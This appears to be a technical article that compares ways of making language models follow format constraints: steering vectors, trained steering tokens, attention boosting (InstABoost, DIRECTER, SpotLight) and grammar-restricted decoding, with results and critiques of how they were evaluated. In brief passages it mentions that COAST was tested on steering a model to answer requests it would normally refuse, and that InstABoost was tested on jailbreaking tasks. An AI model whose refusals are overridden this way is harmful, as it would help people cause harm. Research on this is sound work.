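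The order of the constraints also matters. Radevski and colleagues averaged the gap between the best and worst order of each combination. For pairs in Qwen3 8B, the average gap was 5.3 points with steering tokens and 7.8 with written instructions. For triples, it was 25.5 with tokens, 18.1 with instructions and 15.2 with both. The paper reports lower figures for the same model elsewhere, but written instructions are still less sensitive to order than tokens for triples.

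The joining token becomes unreliable with four constraints. Using Qwen3 14B, the researchers trained a token for JSON and combined it in various ways with constraints on language, letter case, length and sentence count. With four constraints, steering tokens succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, written instructions 64.4 percent, and both together 67.5 percent. For the tokens alone, the average gap between the best and worst order was 60 points, so a set of tokens could work 80 percent of the time in one order and 20 percent in another.

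Summed vectors don't have this problem, since addition gives the same result in any order. Vectors added at different layers take effect in layer order, so the user doesn't have to choose an order separately.

#### Why the summed vectors did so badly

A score of 1.6 percent looks like a devastating result for steering vectors, but the comparison says little about the method of Stolfo and colleagues. Radevski and colleagues followed the method of Panickssery and colleagues. They multiplied every vector by 3 and added the sum at layer 10. They didn't choose a layer for each instruction, use separate layers, or adjust the weights to a target as equation 2 does. (Their main results table puts a citation to Stolfo and colleagues next to the written instructions, but that row involves no steering vectors.)

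The multiplier of 3 came from tests with one behaviour and stayed the same for combinations of two and three. The sum of three equally long vectors at right angles is 1.7 times as long as each vector, and it is longer if the vectors overlap. Oversteering is therefore a likely cause. A language model judge gave the few answers that met all their constraints an average quality score of 1.1 out of 5, barely above the minimum.

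It's also unclear whether combining the vectors was the problem, because the paper doesn't report how well each vector worked alone. If each met its constraint only 13 percent of the time, a pair would meet both about 1.7 percent of the time even without interference. A useful comparison would first tune each vector until it worked alone, then test the vectors together at one layer and at several.

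LM-Steer, an earlier method, also did poorly, scoring 18.1 percent on familiar pairs, perhaps partly because of how Radevski and colleagues combined behaviours. LM-Steer changes the model's final activations with a matrix made by multiplying two smaller ones. To combine behaviours, they add up the first factors, add up the second factors, and multiply the two sums. This also creates unwanted products that mix one behaviour with another. With ordinary numbers, 2 × 3 and 1 × 4 add up to 10, but (2 + 1) × (3 + 4) is 21.

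### Reducing interference

Radevski and colleagues discuss two earlier attempts to make steering vectors combine better. One adjusts the strength of each vector at every token. Its developers steered a model towards Italian and safer answers at once and report fluent text with strong control of both. A program can check the language but not the safety, and Radevski and colleagues object that the evaluation lacked a baseline. Stolfo and colleagues suggest varying the weights of their vectors in a similar way. This could help when constraints matter at different points in the answer. For example, a vector for a closing phrase could stay inactive until the end, so that it wouldn't interfere with a lowercase vector for most of the answer.

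The other attempt trains vectors to be at right angles to each other and to act only on some of the tokens. This should help because adding one vector doesn't change the projections onto the others, and the vectors rarely act on the same token. The method mainly targets qualities such as helpfulness and low toxicity, so it's uncertain how well it would work for JSON or word counts. The researcher also has to know all the behaviours in advance, because adding a new one means recomputing every vector. This removes much of the convenience of having a separate vector for each constraint.

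Putting steering vectors at right angles does not by itself make them combine well. For two existing vectors at one layer, choosing their weights jointly can achieve anything that removing the overlap does, because either way the model receives a mixture of the same two directions. Training can do more, since it can find new directions, but the evidence from steering tokens is mixed. When the joining token started as a copy of the word "and", the penalty that keeps it at right angles to the other tokens raised accuracy on new pairs in Qwen3 4B from 55.2 to 70.8 percent. When it started from zero, the penalty hardly changed accuracy on new triples at its default strength (60.7 percent, against 59.8 without it) and reduced it at both of the other strengths that Radevski and colleagues tried.

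### Conflicting constraints

Two steering vectors can fail together because the vectors interfere or because the constraints themselves conflict. Interference is a fault of the method. For example, an answer in lowercase can easily avoid the word "step", so if the vectors for those two constraints fail together, better directions or weights may solve the problem. No choice of weights can resolve a conflict, such as requiring an answer to be entirely in capitals and entirely in lowercase.

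Many constraints conflict only partially. A JSON object with several fields needs commas between them, which breaks a ban on commas, but an object with a single field can satisfy both constraints. Radevski and colleagues give the example of German with title case. Title case here means capitalising every word, but German capitalises nouns and leaves most other words in lowercase, so the model has to break a German spelling rule to meet both constraints. "Die Katze Schläft" ("the cat sleeps") passes both checks, but the correct spelling is "schläft".

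Written instructions are a rough guide to whether a failure comes from interference or conflict. If the model also fails when it reads both constraints in words, the combination is probably difficult in itself. Radevski and colleagues explain the lower scores of written instructions on new combinations this way. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because combinations of title case with a language or a length were among those where steering tokens improved most on written instructions, so the model could satisfy these constraints together more often than it did when it only read them.

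The dot product between two vectors doesn't show whether their constraints conflict. In the earlier "fish" example, the vectors for including and excluding the word are (5, 0) and (3, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.83, although the instructions contradict each other. Vectors for "all capitals" and "all lowercase" could also be similar because both concern letter case.

Stolfo and colleagues expect that balancing conflicting instructions will need further work. With steering vectors, the only way to set that balance is to adjust the vectors' weights, and making one constraint stronger doesn't specify how to reconcile it with the other. A written prompt can specify this directly, for instance by requesting German with every word capitalised, even where German spelling wouldn't allow it.

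## What does steering cost, and when is another method better?

Steering with a fixed vector usually makes answers slightly worse and occasionally ruins one. Adding the written instruction instead lowers quality by about the same amount on average but makes the model comply much more often, so it is the better choice for most everyday purposes. When the format has to be exactly right, restricting which tokens the model can write is more reliable than either method.

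### Five questions about each answer

Stolfo and colleagues measured quality separately from compliance. For each base query, they had GPT-4o write up to five yes/no questions about what a good answer should contain. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether it explains the political, social and economic climate of the time. GPT-4o then answered each question about the model's response with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and gave a reason. The quality score is the share of questions answered "yes". They ran the evaluation three times and averaged the scores because GPT-4o's answers can vary.

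GPT-4o was not given the constraint, so the score measures only how well an answer addresses the base query. A model can therefore lose points for complying with the constraint. Another question about the Van Buren essay is whether it is in clear, grammatical English, so a perfect essay in German would lose that point. Written instructions succeed more often than vectors, so they probably lose more points this way. If a vector and an instruction lower the score equally, the vector may have damaged the text more.

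For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues scored quality only on the answers they had steered. When the prompt contained the instruction, adding the vector lowered quality slightly in every model except Gemma 2 2B. Without the instruction in the prompt, the losses were somewhat larger, comparable to the loss from adding the written instruction to an unsteered model.

Steering Phi-3 Mini towards conciseness with a weight of 20 lowered the score in a test of 100 answers. Some loss is unavoidable when answers get shorter. Written length limits also lowered the score, and stricter limits lowered it more. The losses from steering were broadly in line with those from written limits.

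Word vectors had the smallest effect. Their largest average drop in score was about 0.03, when Phi-3 Mini was steered to include a word that the prompt didn't ask for. Each answer was scored on five questions, so this is about one lost "yes" in every seven answers. A few individual scores changed by more than 0.4. Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference between the changes caused by steering and those caused by the written instruction, but accept that this doesn't prove the effects are equal.

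Larger weights keep a forbidden word out more reliably but gradually lower average quality, so a user could choose a weight according to how important it is to avoid the word. The average doesn't show how the loss is spread across answers, though. If the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, every answer may have lost 0.1, or one answer in nine may have dropped to 0 while the rest stayed the same.

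### Coherence in the rerun

Heyman and Vandeputte measured coherence when they reran the format experiment. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer, with instructions adapted to allow for languages other than English. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Model | Neither | Vector only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 92.4 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 84.0 |
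| Mistral 7B | 90.5 | 89.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.6 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The vector alone reduced coherence less than the instruction alone in every model, but relative to the accuracy each method added, its loss was smaller only in Mistral 7B. In that model, coherence fell by 0.5 points for every 10 points of accuracy added by the vector and by 1.6 points for every 10 added by the instruction, though the vector added only 13 points of accuracy. The corresponding losses were 3.5 and 1.3 points in Phi-3 Mini, 1.9 and 1.0 in Gemma 2 2B, and about 0.25 for both methods in Gemma 2 9B.

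The averages for vectors include unsteered answers. If about seven in twelve of Phi-3 Mini's answers were steered, the same as the share of its non-language formats that had a vector, the steered answers lost about 10 points on average.

The one-layer method with learned strengths, trained on answers, seems to offer a better trade-off. It scored between 87.6 and 95.5 for coherence, higher than the written instruction in all four models, and it followed far more instructions than the fixed vector did. Learning doesn't always preserve coherence, though. In Gemma 2 9B, the all-layer version trained on answers was 0.6 points more accurate than the one trained on activations, so it would look better on accuracy alone, but it scored 82.3 for coherence, compared with 95.1.

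### How steered answers go wrong

Stolfo and colleagues describe three of the ten largest drops in quality in Phi-3 Mini. In the first, the prompt is for a story in list format about Wan Wan, a film villain, and the steering vector is meant to make the model write in capitals. The model writes entirely in capitals but starts to repeat itself. Items 14 and 16 are the same sentence about Wan Wan's redemption being a miracle, and item 17 begins like item 15. The quality score falls from 1 to 0.4.

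The second question is how the 13 colonies differed from Britain's other colonies in North America. The steered model lists ten of the thirteen correctly, then completes the list with Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi, each with a note that it was not originally a British colony. The drop in score from 0.8 to 0 probably overstates the harm, because the unsteered answer also wrongly described the Middle and Southern colonies as separate from the thirteen, an error GPT-4o seems to have missed.

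The third answer is a limerick whose last line doesn't rhyme, and its score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Stolfo and colleagues consider this a small, arbitrary difference rather than serious damage.

Other failures are easier to recognise, such as the "<<<" that the title vector sometimes produced, or section headings with nothing beneath them.

Stolfo and colleagues found these problems more often in Phi-3 and Mistral than in the Gemma models. They suggest that Gemma's longer training may make it more robust. In the rerun, however, the vectors reduced coherence more in Gemma 2 2B (5.5 points) than in Mistral 7B (0.7 points), although both models had vectors for the same number of formats.

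#### Why the checks reward bad answers

IFEval's programs check only form, so an answer with empty sections passes. This flaw is more serious because Stolfo and colleagues used the programs to choose the layer for each vector as well as to report results, so their search favours layers whose answers pass most often.

Suppose steering at layer 10 produces six good answers out of eight, each with proper sections, while steering at layer 20 produces seven with the right headings, four of which contain only headings. The program would select layer 20. The perplexity filter might not remove the empty answers, because a list of different headings isn't necessarily repetitive. It also wouldn't remove an answer that includes Missouri among the 13 colonies, since the sentence is fluent.

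The filter can even miss repetition. Validation answers had a much lower length limit than test answers, so a loop that began after that limit would not have appeared during the search. A list like the one about Wan Wan could plausibly have reached the limit before it began to repeat.

A better score would penalize failures of content as heavily as failures of form. AxBench, which Heyman and Vandeputte also used, does this by taking the harmonic mean of its scores for concept, fluency and relevance. A fluent answer to the wrong question that scores 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. Using GPT-4o to score every layer this way would have been expensive, so Stolfo and colleagues used perplexity instead.

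### Can steering avoid the side effects?

One way to reduce the damage is to change the activation more carefully. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the fact that the directions a model uses for different features overlap, so a steering vector also moves the activation along features that it was not meant to change. They define collateral damage as the average squared change of this kind:

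E[(f·(x − h))²]

Here h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and f stands for the directions of all the features the researcher didn't want to change.

Nobody has a full list of the features worth protecting, so COAST uses activations recorded on ordinary text as a substitute. It treats the directions in which these activations are typically large as the ones most worth protecting. When steering, it keeps the activation's length and fixes how closely it should point towards the target. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST is designed to choose the one with the least collateral damage. It adds between 0.9 and 4 percent overhead to running the model.

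On Qwen2.5 14B, more collateral damage was correlated with lower accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks (correlations stronger than −0.9). Stronger steering would tend to increase the damage and lower the accuracy, so this doesn't show that the paper's damage measure captures what lowers accuracy. The paper also reports up to 20 percent higher accuracy than ordinary activation addition for the same steering success. Success here means getting the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, so the improvement may be different for instructions like "no commas" or "answer in JSON".

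COAST also can't fix a bad target. If the vector for several sections makes a model write headings without text, moving towards it more gently may have the same result.

### Strengthening the instruction in the prompt

If the prompt can contain the instruction, a researcher can increase the model's attention to it instead of adding a vector. This avoids the problem of specifying arguments, such as the number in "use 6 sections", because the prompt already contains them. The researcher also doesn't need to average over pairs of prompts.

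Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) propose a simple version called InstABoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. InstABoost adds a constant B to the score of every instruction token before an attention head converts its scores into percentages. This multiplies the weight of those tokens by e^B relative to the rest. If the instruction receives 10 percent of the attention, a multiplier of 5 raises its weight to 0.5 against 0.9 for everything else, or about 36 percent of the total. A multiplier of 100 would raise the share to 92 percent and leave 8 percent for the user's question and the answer so far.

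Too large a boost therefore makes a model neglect the question. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) shows the same problem with a related method, SpotLight, which raises attention to the instruction only when that attention falls below a target share. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B is told to use the word "blue" and avoid discussing investments, but it writes about Bitcoin. It follows both instructions when the target is 10 percent, but its text becomes incoherent when the target is extreme.

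Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 15 tasks on emotion, AI persona, jailbreaking, toxicity, truthfulness and general questions. On the emotion tasks, the model expressed the requested emotion in 87 percent of answers with InstABoost, 69 percent with the instruction alone and 53 percent with the best vector method. Strengthening the vector methods sharply reduced the fluency of answers to a set of harmful requests, but strengthening InstABoost did not. None of the tasks constrained format, so these results don't show how well InstABoost would work for JSON or lowercase text.

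#### Checking each token

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tests format constraints. For every earlier token, each layer of a model stores a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The paper's method, DIRECTER, multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 and leaves the values unchanged.

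A factor of 100 would normally ruin the text, so the method checks every token before accepting it:

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities without steering.
2. It computes them again with the enlarged keys in all layers.
3. If the steered run's favourite token has at least half the probability of the unsteered run's favourite, both measured in the unsteered run, the method accepts the steered result.
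4. Otherwise it steers only the more influential half of the layers and tries again, until a result passes or no layers are left.

Suppose the unsteered model gives "Together" a probability of 0.4 and "over" 0.25. If steering favours "over", the method accepts it because 0.25 is above the threshold, which is half of 0.4. It would reject a token with a probability of 0.1. When the second most likely token is below the threshold, steering can't change the choice, so the method saves time by skipping steps 2 to 4.

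Kang and Kim tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with IFEval, always keeping the instruction in the prompt. Steering raised the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction from 73.5 to 78.8 percent, and the share of individual instructions it followed from 81.5 to 84.8 percent. In one example, the model had to write a song criticising a Taylor Swift hit without using the word "Together". The unsteered model quoted the hit's title, which contains the word, while the steered model wrote about "never ever getting over this".

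Their second test shows oversteering more clearly than IFEval can, because it scores content separately. The model has to solve maths word problems and present its answers in a required format:

| Method | Format correct (%) | Maths correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Written instruction with worked examples | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| SpotLight, original setting | 98.8 | 38.0 |
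| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

With SpotLight's original setting, the model follows the format almost perfectly but gets most of the maths wrong. A program that checked only the format would rank this setting far above the plain instruction. DIRECTER avoids this loss of accuracy, but so does a prompt with worked examples, which needs no access to the model's internals. On IFEval, worked examples helped much less.

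About 40 percent of DIRECTER's accuracy gain on IFEval may have little to do with which tokens it emphasises. The method raised the average of the two IFEval accuracy scores from 77.5 to 81.8 percent by emphasising the instruction. When Kang and Kim instead enlarged the keys of randomly chosen prompt tokens, the average was 79.2 percent, with some variation between runs.

The check is effective. With fixed steering strengths, weak settings helped slightly and strong ones sharply reduced accuracy. GPT-4o mini rated text quality at 4.40 out of 5 with DIRECTER and 4.39 without steering, and judged that answers achieved the prompt's main goal more often with DIRECTER (91.7 against 84.8 percent). DIRECTER slowed text generation by about 16 percent.

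The same check also improved SpotLight and PASTA, a similar attention method, so it might help a steering vector too, but only if the prompt contained the instruction. The check keeps the model close to what it would have written without steering. When a user just asks for facts about Messi, an opening bracket is a very unlikely first token, so the check would reject it even if the vector was meant to produce a JSON object.

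### Restricting the output to a grammar

For formats such as JSON, software can control the output directly by enforcing a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. At each step, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid string, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and lets the model choose from the rest. After an opening brace, for example, JSON allows a quotation mark or a closing brace, but not the word "Sure". The model can stop only when the object is complete.

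If the answer finishes before it reaches the token limit, its syntax is certain to be valid. No vector or written instruction offers that.

A grammar could enforce most of the other IFEval formats too. The software can ban commas by blocking every token that contains one, and force lowercase by blocking tokens with capital letters. It can also limit the answer to one of three fixed replies, which steering vectors never achieved without the instruction. This extends logit bias from single words to whole structures. In the Taboo experiment, banning matching tokens was also far more reliable than steering.

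The guarantee covers only the form, so an object that gives Messi's birthplace as "seven" is still valid JSON. Stricter rules can require a number in a field for goals, but they can't make the number correct, and they may leave no way to mark the answer as unknown. Restrictions can also produce awkward text, because the software removes the model's most likely token without changing the processing that made it likely. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may fill the fields badly, so it makes sense to include the instruction there as well.

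Grammars are much less useful for constraints without exact rules. Nobody can write a practical grammar that accepts all good German and nothing else, and a rule that stops an answer after 50 words doesn't make it a good short answer. Vectors work fairly well for both German and brevity, since these constraints affect the whole text.

When a program can check the result, another option is to have the model revise its answer. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports that revising the first response raised compliance by up to 7 percentage points for prompts with two instructions and 4 points for prompts with ten. Revision takes extra computing time and doesn't guarantee success, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

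### What each method needs

The methods differ mainly in how much access they need and what they can promise:

| Method | Instruction in the prompt | Access to the model | Work for a new constraint | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | required | none | write a sentence | none |
| Fixed vector | not needed | activations | make pairs, choose layer and weight | none |
| Instruction and vector | required | activations | the same as for a vector | none |
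| InstABoost | required | attention scores | choose a strength | none |
| DIRECTER | required | stored keys | mark the instruction | each token was plausible without steering |
| Grammar | optional | next-token probabilities | write the rules | valid form in a finished answer |

Several methods are unavailable to most users of commercial models, because companies that provide models over the internet don't normally let customers change activations or attention scores. These companies can still offer grammar restrictions without revealing either.

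### How much is left for steering to improve?

Adding a steering vector to an instruction can help only when the instruction alone fails, so the vector's value depends on how often that happens. In Kang and Kim's tests, larger models failed less often. Llama 3.2 1B scored 61.3 percent on IFEval without steering, and DIRECTER added 0.3 points. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 63.9, 72.4 and 81.6 percent without steering, and DIRECTER added 3.2, 2.0 and 1.9 points. In the 14B model, that removed about a tenth of the failures.

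Newer small models do well on single constraints but much worse on some combinations of three, as Radevski and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B. Combined constraints are therefore a better target for improvement than simple instructions, but the evidence for steering vectors is weakest there.

These models are small even for 2025. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and presumably fail IFEval's simple instructions less often, but the steering studies don't test them on IFEval or on harder successors such as IFBench. The one-fifth failure rate above may therefore not apply to current leading models, and the scores don't show how well those models do on the harder tests.

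We also don't know whether format vectors work in much larger models. Stolfo and colleagues, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Xie all tested them on models with at most 9 billion parameters. Other kinds of steering have been tested on models with 14 billion. DIRECTER improved compliance in one model of that size, the trained tokens of Radevski and colleagues controlled JSON in another, and COAST changed refusals at the same size. None of these methods uses an averaged instruction vector, and 14 billion parameters is still small. A larger model might represent formats more cleanly, which would help steering, or it might already comply so often that a vector would add almost nothing.

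### Practical and scientific uses

Steering is most useful to someone who runs a small open model and has a constraint that affects the whole answer, such as lowercase or brevity. That person can keep the instruction in the prompt, add a vector, and check the results for form and content. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector raised accuracy by 12.2 points and lowered coherence by 4.6, which may be worthwhile if breaking the constraint would be a serious problem. In Mistral 7B, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and coherence fell by 0.9, so there was no reason to use the vector. The vector's adjustable weight also helps when a user wants somewhat shorter answers but doesn't need an exact limit.

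Using a vector without the instruction is harder to justify. It saves a few prompt tokens but takes more preparation, works less often and can introduce errors that pass a format check. If the output has to be valid JSON because another program will read it, a grammar is the obvious choice. A vector could still be useful when a written rule is unreliable because other text in the prompt contradicts it, but an operator would have to test the vector against such text first.

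For research, steering without the instruction is the more useful experiment. A vector that makes the model write in capitals can provide evidence about how the model represents them, even if it succeeds less often than a prompt, provided that the successful answers still make sense. A grammar provides no such evidence because it can force any model to write in capitals.
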